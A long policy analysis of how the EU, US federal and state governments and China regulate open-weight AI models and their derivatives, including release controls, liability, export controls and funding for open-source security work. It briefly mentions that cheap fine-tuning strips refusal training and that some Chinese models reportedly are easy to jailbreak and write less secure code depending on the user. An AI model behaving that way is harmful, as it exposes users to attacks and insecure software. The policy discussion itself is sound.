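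An open-source software steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and helps keep it viable. An individual cannot be a steward. A steward must write down and follow a cybersecurity policy that covers how the project handles vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. If it takes part in development, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking any of these rules.

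The article that sets out the stewards' duties doesn't apply until 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A company that sells a product built on an open-source AI library may therefore have a reporting duty today while the foundation supporting the library has none.

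### American testing is voluntary and reportedly skips open models

President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities.

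The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help choose those partners. The order does not mention open weights, and it expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model.

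The agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at White House meetings, the framework requires a covered model to be closed-source, a condition that isn't in the order. An open-weight model with the same hacking abilities as a covered model could therefore fall outside the review. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) confirmed the exemption with three unnamed people familiar with the policy.

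The reports differ slightly on who benefits from the exemption. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies, while the definition Axios reported would exclude open models from any country. The difference matters less because a voluntary scheme was unlikely to bring in Chinese developers anyway. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. Officials were separately negotiating any limits on the use of Chinese models.

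It is not publicly known whether the exemption still stands. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. An American company about to publish powerful weights would be wise to ask officials rather than rely on summer press reports.

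The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The government's temporary restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June make that easier to believe, since a company might cooperate to avoid similar treatment. An American developer of open models could feel the same pressure before a release, but the government would have much less leverage afterwards.

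### Who must hire an auditor by 31 December?

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force.

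According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies then promised that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

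The pledge covers some open developers, because it applies to whole companies and OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia have all published open weights. But none of the listed commitments mentions open models, so an audit could examine only a company's closed services. Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI did not sign, and neither did any volunteer developers.

The task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The dated pledges remain voluntary, even though the task force warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility."

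### California and New York

American developers' firmest legal duties come from state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that would also require outside audits.

The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters would exceed the EU threshold but reach only 12% of the states' threshold. Neither state exempts open weights. California's definition of deploying a model includes letting others modify or copy it, which fits an open-weight release well.

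When a developer above the threshold releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, which in California means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also include their assessments of catastrophic risk and the steps they took to reduce it. They must also publish a general framework for managing such risks. In California, a catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

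Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of these laws with a draft federal bill, gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, California allows 24 hours. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

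The effect of these general requirements depends largely on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the way California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One choice is how much a transparency report on an open model should include about altered copies. A lenient official could accept an assessment that covers only the model as released and omits the altered version an attacker would use.

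### China's binding rules and its guidance

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been binding since 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the underlying model is open or closed, so Moonshot and Z.ai must follow them when they run a public chatbot there. The measures were not designed for the separate activity of posting weights for others to download. Özcan and colleagues observe that the rules concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to problems specific to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected behaviour.

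TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, deals with open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee advises open-source developers and communities to work together more closely to strengthen rules on disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and settle who is responsible for security.

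The framework doesn't legally bind open developers. It is guidance with no penalties of its own, whereas China's binding law consists of statutes, regulations and mandatory national standards. Chinese companies may still have good reason to follow the framework because the committee behind it is so close to their regulators, and parts of it could appear in later standards.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which contains no list of prohibited uses. Adding one would bring the release closer to TC260's recommendation but would violate the Open Source Initiative's first freedom, to use a system for any purpose. Such a list might also have little effect. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

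### Four people ask what they owe

The table shows how these rules apply to a company that releases frontier weights, a volunteer who fine-tunes them at home, a hub that hosts both versions, and an unpaid maintainer of inference software, which runs finished models.

| | European Union | US federal | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company releasing frontier weights | Full duties if the model has systemic risk; otherwise a copyright policy and training summary, plus documentation if the licence doesn't qualify | No binding duty to submit to testing; an auditor if it is one of the six signatories | Transparency report and incident reporting above 10²⁶ operations; more for large developers | Binding rules for its public services; guidance for its releases |
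| Volunteer publishing a derivative | Almost never any model duties | None | None in practice | Guidance only, unless the volunteer runs a public service |
| Hub | Must handle reports of illegal content; no model duties for other people's uploads | None specific to hosting models | None for other people's models | Guidance for open-source communities |
| Unpaid maintainer | None; a supporting foundation may be a steward from December 2027 | None | None | Guidance only |

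Ordinary law also applies to all four. A volunteer who uses a model to break into a computer commits a crime in any of these places, and Trump's June order directs prosecutors to prioritize such cases. The order targets whoever carries out the attack and does not make it an offence to publish a model that someone else later misuses.

### What the company can't do after release

The company can meet most of its duties before publishing the model by testing it, writing the documentation and, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, finding out how dangerous an altered version might be. Duties that continue after publication are harder to meet.

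Incident reporting is the clearest example. Under California law, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but it may never discover one that involves a private copy of its model. It could comply fully and have nothing to report while several groups misuse the model. Giving hosts and users an easy way to tell the developer about problems can help somewhat.

Duties to reduce risk or withdraw a model don't reach private copies either. The AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under such an order, Z.ai could delete its GLM-5.2 page and ask hubs to remove their copies, but little more.

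Labels on AI-generated content have a similar weakness. The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and open-source systems are not exempt. A company can mark everything its own website produces, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can skip the labelling step and remove marks that the developer built into the weights.

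California requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. This duty ends for a model once the developer publishes its weights.

### Why the other three owe so little

The volunteer falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models because the modification uses too little computing power. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 4 × 10²⁴, which would take a single chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second more than 300 years. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the threshold exempts harmless hobbyists as well as anyone who publishes an unrestricted copy.

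The volunteer's position changes if the derivative becomes a product. For example, someone who turns it into a tool for screening job applicants is supplying a high-risk system, and the open licence no longer reduces their obligations.

The hub's main EU duties come from the Digital Services Act, which covers companies that store content for users. The hub must let people report illegal content, act on those reports and explain its decisions to affected uploaders, but it has no general duty to search for illegal material. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market. A hub such as Hugging Face can still be a provider or manufacturer of the models and libraries it makes itself.

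That leaves the hub free to decide how carefully to check uploads. Hugging Face's malware scans and ClawHub's daily checks are therefore largely company policies that they could tighten or drop without changing their obligations under the AI Act's model rules.

Open-source maintainers have the fewest legal duties under EU rules but may still end up with more work. The AI Act requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to give the system's maker the information it needs, but exempts people who publish open-source tools. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to someone who contributes code without running a business on it. From December 2027, however, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer. Thousands of companies may use the same library, so the maintainer, who has no legal duty to fix the flaw, could receive the same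 report from many of them.

The manufacturer must fix the problem in its own product, and if it writes a patch for the component, it must share the code with the maintainer where appropriate. A maintainer with a long queue of reports will find a tested patch much more useful than another one.

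## Should governments control the release of weights?

The duties described so far mostly let developers decide whether to publish. Three bills before the US Congress would give the government a say in that decision. Such a rule has to apply before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and it has to account for developers the government doesn't control.

If a company in another country posted a model that was better at breaking into computers than any earlier open-weight model, officials who read about the release the next morning would be dealing with copies in dozens of countries. On a one-gigabit connection, a model with 27 billion parameters takes about seven minutes to download at 16 bits per parameter, and a model the size of Kimi K3, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes about three hours.

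### The case for deciding before publication

Supporters of control point out that allowing the release of a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a harmless one, because a government can lift a delay but can't recall released weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, since users can remove that training. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

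A review that can block a release is worth having if:

p × c × s × H > D

Here p is the chance that the model would cause serious harm, c is the chance that the review would catch the problem, H is the size of the harm, s is the share of that harm that blocking the release would prevent, and D is the loss to honest users from the delay.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and a review would catch half of such harmful models. If attackers have no substitute, s is 1 and the review saves $100 million on average, which justifies a delay costing $50 million. If a foreign model would let attackers do 90% of the damage anyway, s falls to 0.1 and the review saves only $10 million, less than the delay costs. Two people who agree about a model's dangers can therefore disagree about blocking it because they have different views of what substitutes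 attackers have.

### The case against restrictions

The best-known statement of the opposing case is an industry letter of 24 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google. The signatories argue that a business or university can adapt a downloaded model without paying to train one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task, and that it keeps control of its data and of where the model runs. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to these models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries.

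Competition among hosting firms partly explains the low prices. Any company with servers can offer the same open model, so none can charge much more than the computing costs. Openness can also help defenders, as it helped Hugging Face in July. A government that had blocked every model that would process attack code would have blocked GLM-5.2.

The letter makes a stronger case for possible benefits than for measured ones, as EconoTimes points out. Özcan and colleagues cite a study projecting that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but they found little research on open-weight models specifically. A rule covering a few of the most capable models would not affect most of those benefits. The signatories themselves ask for targeted measures and concede that developers may have limited oversight of a model after release.

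Badly drafted rules could still do a lot of damage. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) says that many proposals assume one company makes a product, distributes it and controls what happens afterwards. In California, open-source developers pointed out this mistake in recent bills, and lawmakers changed the text but kept their safety goals. This suggests that some of the conflict is about drafting. Drafting is easier to fix than a disagreement over whether to have rules at all, although volunteers rarely have lawyers to read bills for them.

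Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Masnick (2026), a critic of Anthropic's position, writes that OpenAI and Google signed days later, after news coverage had focused on their absence. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and had released no open weights, did not sign. It says it opposes a ban, but Masnick argues that the restrictions it wants would take away what makes open models useful.

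Closed developers don't always gain from strict rules, though, because the rules would cover their releases too. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than one of the bills already in Congress and says it puts the company's business interests first.

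### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Who checks the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
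| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service.

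The FRONTIER Act has been public the longest. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The introduced version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), plainly covers open weights. Under the bill, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, and releasing a model's weights is an example of a "substantial modification". A company that had run a model as a closed service for a year would therefore have to publish a new report, including its risk assessments, before or when it released the weights.

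The July text is much less clear about derivatives. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts both the original run and any later fine-tuning toward that total. This could mean that a volunteer who fine-tunes such a model for an afternoon has trained a frontier model, and must publish a report or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. It could also mean that the volunteer doesn't have to report, having done almost none of the computing. Congress could add a sentence to clarify which interpretation applies.

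The requirements would also depend on company size. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed organisation to keep checking whether its safeguards were adequate. A well-funded start-up could fall below those thresholds and publish an equally capable model. It would still have to produce the public report, and it would also need a yearly audit if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million.

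The bill also partly avoids the problem of the moving baseline. A developer can't excuse dangerous information by showing that another AI model already provides it, because the exemption for public information doesn't count AI models as sources. But the bill limits weapons-related risk to "assistance that is not publicly available". A lawyer could argue that help from a free foreign model is publicly available, and a court might then have to decide which wording takes priority.

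In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding of danger. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. Forty-five days is long enough to retest a model that is still private. If the order came two days after the model's weights were published, it could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but existing copies would still work after the order expired.

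The July version would also have stopped states from adding requirements on the same subjects. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, and neither would the other two bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

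None of the three bills had become law by early December, and they might take effect too late for the models that prompted them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would apply 18 months after passage, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately.

### Testing and licensing

Mandatory testing examines a finished model before publication. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. For open weights, a useful test would have to cover altered copies as well as the released model, and someone would have to be able to act on a bad result.

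Governments can act on results by blocking particular releases or by requiring developers to get a licence before any release. If officials don't have time to examine a model, its developer can still release it under a blocking power but has to wait under licensing. Licensing is therefore safer, but its delays hurt honest developers, and it gives officials a power they could use to favour particular companies.

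Licensing a few frontier models looks feasible. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 in 22 days. If 30 models a year needed approval and each took that long, testing would take 660 days, or most of the year for about two teams. Licensing derivatives isn't feasible because there are too many. An approval for open release would have to cover whatever people later made from the weights, so a cautious official might refuse many models that would be acceptable as hosted services.

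### Releasing models in tiers

Tiered release replaces a yes-or-no decision with several levels of access. Özcan and colleagues propose basing the degree of openness on a careful risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer might first offer a model only through its own service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them later if the evidence was reassuring. Many open models would go straight to publication. Some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others, so it makes little sense to treat them all alike.

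It is unclear what would count as demonstrating safety. A developer can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but safeguards keep people from using it. For open weights, safeguards are weak evidence of safety as long as cheap fine-tuning can remove them. In practice, a tiered system would have to sort models mainly by what they can do after someone has altered them.

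Delaying the release of a model that can hack makes the release safer if vetted defenders use the time well, but delay helps much less for a model that can help design a pathogen. A tiered rule could therefore set a release date for the hacking model, but would have to require new evidence of protection before the pathogen model is released.

Tiered release depends on keeping the middle tiers secure. If a hundred researchers have copies of the weights, any of them could leak the weights, and one leak would make the model public. Letting researchers run experiments on the developer's machines instead would reduce that risk but also limit what they could study.

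### Who pays when a derivative causes harm?

Liability leaves developers free to publish weights but makes them pay for some of the resulting harm. It applies after the harm has occurred, so it works as prevention only if developers expect to lose in court. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties contribute to a system.

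The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a product containing an open model can therefore be liable for defects in the model, while a hobbyist who published the model for free is not.

In the United States, a model statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball would make whoever fine-tunes an AI model the developer of the new version. This is fair to the original company, which can't supervise thousands of strangers. But if a volunteer with $20,000 removes a model's refusals and someone uses the copy to cause $200 million in losses, the victims can recover only 0.01% of that from the volunteer.

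If the original developer had to pay for all harm done with its model or its derivatives, many companies would stop publishing weights, because none could price the risk of every future derivative. A court could instead ask whether the company took reasonable care before release. Anyone publishing a capable model today should expect people to remove its refusals. A developer would therefore have a good defence if it had thoroughly tested a copy altered in this way and found little added danger, but a weak one if it had never run such a test.

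The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The July intrusion at Hugging Face is that sort of case. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the rule seems to fit accidents better than misuse, because a criminal who tells an open model to attack a hospital intends the result. Victims of misuse would also have to prove which model the attacker used.

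### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it meets set conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers from certain lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A safe harbour could work for open weights if the conditions included testing altered copies of the model and publishing the results. But a developer that expects never to be sued has no reason to accept the conditions, so lawmakers would first need a credible liability rule.

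The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law instead. Leading American companies want permission to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. The proposal would give them that permission if they committed to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. American companies now release open models irregularly, so developers find it hard to plan around them.

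This form of release control is unusual because it is meant to increase the number of releases. The evaluation could still stop a particular model, but a schedule puts pressure on the evaluator. If a company must release a model by March and the evaluator finds a problem in February, everyone involved has a reason to downplay it. The law would need to let a company miss a release without losing its protection, while preventing it from using safety as an excuse to withhold models indefinitely.

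### Where export controls can still work

Export controls restrict what people may send or show to foreigners. In June, the Commerce Department used them to require a licence before any foreign person, even inside the United States, could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The order was crude, but it worked because Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled.

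Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models after developers have lost control of them, but only at "the right chokepoints". A useful chokepoint must involve something that stays scarce when the weights are free, and chips are the clearest example. Kimi K3 needs so many chips that limiting their sale could reduce the number of groups able to run it at full size, although it would not affect small models that run on a laptop.

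Governments could also control unpublished weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it in May. Such controls can help prevent stolen or sold models from being released openly, but most open developers release models they trained themselves.

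Controls on access to closed models might also slow foreign open developers. EconoTimes describes a White House memorandum of 23 April alleging that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. If the allegation is right, foreign open models get some of their ability from querying American services. Blocking those queries would delay later models but would not affect those already published.

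### When the dangerous model comes from abroad

The imaginary foreign release separates the controls that work on publication from those that work on use.

| Control | On a domestic model before release | On a foreign model copied within hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Can find a danger in time to stop publication | Can identify the danger and warn people |
| Licensing | Can prevent publication | Can stop domestic companies from hosting or selling the model |
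| Tiered release | Can start with vetted users | None, unless the foreign developer uses tiers too |
| Liability | Gives the developer a reason to be careful | Can reach domestic hosts, and a foreign developer with assets in the country |
| Export controls | Can restrict access to unpublished weights | Can limit chips for running the model or training the next one |
| Safe harbour | Can reward tested releases | Can encourage a safer domestic alternative |

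A government could also tell hubs to delete the model. Hugging Face would have to obey a valid order in the countries where it operates, but weights are often posted elsewhere too. For example, Alibaba's Qwen team also posts its weights on ModelScope, a Chinese hub. Anyone with a copy could upload it again under another name.

Restricting domestic hosts helps against casual misuse, such as fake nude images made by people who would use a website but wouldn't install a model. It works badly against skilled hackers, who would keep their private copies while law-abiding security teams lost theirs. For a model that is mainly good at hacking, a ban on domestic use could leave the country less safe than no ban.

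The availability of foreign models also weakens the argument for controlling domestic releases, though it doesn't defeat it. In September, Hedlin (2026) observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. If an American company wants to release a model weaker than the best Chinese open model, s in the earlier formula is close to zero and blocking the release achieves very little. For a model equal to the best closed ones, s could be close to 1 for several months. A sensible American rule would therefore apply only to models well beyond anything already public, and would affect few open releases in a typical year.

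### If the United States and China act together

An agreement between the United States and China would matter much more than any American bill. If both countries withheld weights above a certain level of ability, and the best open developer elsewhere were a year behind, the rest of the world would get about a year to prepare instead of almost no time. Such an agreement could cover most of the field for a while. By one count that Hedlin cites, American developers produced 59 significant AI models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, compared with one each from France and Britain.

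Breaking such an agreement would be easy to detect, because the model would be public. Inspectors would find it far harder to detect secret training. But they would detect a published model too late to prevent its release. The agreement would depend on each government trusting the other to stop its companies before they published a model, and on neither country suffering a leak.

Hedlin argues that the United States would find it easier to reach an agreement with China if it published frontier open models of its own, because both countries would then be giving up something comparable. If only China had models covered by the limits, an American proposal might look like a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. This is persuasive as diplomacy, but building up an American open-weight industry also creates more companies with a reason to oppose limits.

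He also suggests sharing American methods for making open models safer, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The comparison fits developers, who generally don't want their models to cause disasters, but it doesn't fit some users. A reactor operator wants the safety systems to keep working, while a person planning an attack with an open model will try to remove its safeguards. Shared methods would help most if they kept dangerous abilities out of the weights.

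An agreement could allow open weights but require developers in both countries to test altered copies of their models before release and delay any model that exceeded an agreed danger level. This would be easier for China to accept than a ban, since its companies have built much of their popularity abroad on free models. The two sides would still have to agree on the tests, and a government that considered hacking ability a national asset might be reluctant to show the other what its models could do.

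### Would restrictions send users to foreign models?

Users have already largely moved to Chinese open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and attributes much of their success to price. This shift happened while American developers were free to publish whatever they liked, so release controls can't be the main cause. Irregular releases and the fear of distillation seem to have mattered more.

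Further restrictions could still push more users toward Chinese models. Suppose a licensing dispute keeps a new American open model off the market. Of the 100,000 companies that would have used it, 60,000 choose a Chinese open model, 30,000 pay for an American closed one and 10,000 do without. Most of the 100,000 would then be using a model that American officials never approved. The Manhattan Institute cites testing that found Chinese models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and says several write less secure code depending on who the user is. The restriction would have reduced the risks of releasing the American model but exposed more companies to these security flaws.

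The size of this effect depends on what the government restricts. A three-week test of one very powerful model would change few companies' choice of supplier. A broad licensing system might change more, because companies avoid building on products whose next version may never be released. Restrictions on small models would be the most damaging and the least useful, since good foreign substitutes exist and few small models add much danger.

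Governments could also compete for users directly. Hedlin proposes that the United States promise to pay developers for open models that meet published standards of performance and safety, with total funding in the tens of billions of dollars. Developers would receive the money only after delivering a qualifying model. Officials would have influence over American releases without needing the power to forbid them, though foreign companies could ignore the offer. The government would still have to write a safety standard that remained meaningful after other people altered the weights.

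## How can authorities work with open-source communities?

Much of the work that keeps open AI safe, such as patching libraries and checking uploads, falls to people with no legal duty to do it. A government can stop a company from publishing a model but can't order a volunteer to fix a bug, so authorities that want more of this work have to fund it, join in or make it easier. CISA wrote in 2024 that government's role is to "show up as a community member".

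There are six main ways to do this. The speeds in the table are rough judgements.

| Option | How fast it works | Whom it reaches | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying maintainers and auditors | Days if they know the code, months if they don't | Everyone who installs the fixes | Governments and companies that use the code | Money goes to famous projects or runs out |
| Shared disclosure channels | Days, once the channel exists | Members first, sometimes the public later | Members | Organisations keep embarrassing incidents to themselves |
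| Checks and removals at hubs | Minutes for a scan, days for a disputed removal | Everyone who downloads from that hub | The hub | Copies move elsewhere, or filters block harmless models |
| Standards drafted in public | Months or years | Whoever adopts them | Employers of the people who take part | Large companies dominate, or nobody adopts the result |
| Early consultation on laws | Months | Everyone the law covers | Governments and participants | Volunteers can't take part, or exemptions grow too wide |
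| Release practices developers adopt themselves | From the next release | Users of that developer's models | The developer | The developer drops them when a rival moves first |

### Paying maintainers and auditors

Money helps most when a known flaw needs someone to fix it. By late May 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had reported about 1,500 flaws that maintainers had not yet patched. If each one took ten hours to fix, and a full-time maintainer worked 1,700 hours a year, fixing them all would take about nine people a year. At $150,000 each, that would cost around $1.3 million. The hours and salary are invented, but even a total ten times higher would be small for a government.

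Finding the right people to work on an open-source project is hard. Someone new may need months to learn the project well enough to change it safely, and the few who already know it may not want to turn a hobby into a job. Audits without money for repairs can also make things worse by adding to the maintainers' workload, so a sensible grant would pay for both the audit and the repairs.

CISA thinks every company that uses open-source code in its products should contribute to that code. It cites research by Harvard and the University of Toronto, which estimated that the world's open-source software would cost $4.15 billion to produce and has created $8.8 trillion in value. But a company benefits from a library whether or not it pays, so many will leave others to pay. A public fund avoids this problem. GitHub's *Advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act to protect open source*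 links to the company's campaign for a European Sovereign Tech Fund, which would help pay to maintain open-source software.

A small OpenAI programme, Patch the Planet, shows how quickly money and expert help can work. It pays security researchers and gives them OpenAI's tools to turn their findings into finished fixes. According to *Security and Vendor response*, Saini's analysis for the British industry body OpenUK, more than 30 projects have joined, including the Python language and the download tool cURL. The projects accepted dozens of fixes from an early five-day sprint. But these are some of the best-known projects in the world, and an obscure library for loading AI models may need the help more.

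### Should paying members get fixes first?

Patch the Planet is a small part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defence programme. Several other companies launched programmes to find or fix flaws around the same time.

| Programme | What it offers | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak (May 2026) | Models that refuse less security work, plus Patch the Planet | Defenders whom OpenAI has verified, and the projects it helps |
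| IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell (May 2026) | Fixes adapted to the old versions of software that customers still run | Subscribers, with a premium tier so far limited to financial firms |
| Chainguard's Athena (June 2026) | A private pool of unpublished flaws, and patched software | Members and Chainguard's customers |
| Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance (July 2026) | Open tools for securing models and AI agents | Anyone who uses the tools |

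Saini worries that paying members may receive a fix before the public does. Athena's members, which include JPMorganChase, Cisco and Cloudflare, submit flaws through an encrypted portal and decide how long to keep them secret. Chainguard can then send members a patched version before anyone announces the flaw. The companies say they keep flaws secret because attackers can now turn a published patch into a working attack within hours. Saini concedes that this reasoning is "not obviously wrong".

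Keeping a fix private protects members but leaves everyone else vulnerable for longer. As an invented example, suppose a programme holds 100 fixes for 30 days before releasing them to the public, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding each flaw on their own in that time. Attackers would find about ten flaws that only members had been able to fix. Capable open models make such independent discovery more likely. Fixes also get harder to keep secret as the membership grows, because an attacker who steals one member's patched software can compare it with the public version to find the flaws.

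Members have made commitments that partly address the concern. Red Hat, a founding member of Nvidia's alliance and a partner in Daybreak, promises to submit every fix it develops for Lightwell to the original public project. It says the best way to defend open source is in public, "with maintainers in control". The concern also applies less to Lightwell than to Athena, since much of Lightwell's work is adapting fixes for customers who can't move to the latest version. When the original fix is already public, those customers pay mainly for convenience.

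But a submitted fix enters the public software only after a maintainer reviews and accepts it, and maintainers are short of time. Saini points out that no vendor publishes the two figures needed to judge how much the public benefits: how long the public waits for a fix after members receive it, and what share of findings lead to a fix in the public project. Chainguard does publish other figures, but they measure Athena's activity and give very little indication of what the public received. At launch, it said that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and shipped over 2,000 patches across 500 projects.

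Until the companies publish those numbers, their commitments deserve only limited trust. Governments could ask for the numbers as a condition of buying the services. From December 2027, the EU will require manufacturers to share patches with maintainers, which will also help.

Access to the models is uneven too. OpenAI considers an organisation's capability when deciding whom to approve for Daybreak's less restricted models, and a volunteer who maintains a library alone may find capability harder to demonstrate than a bank's security department would.

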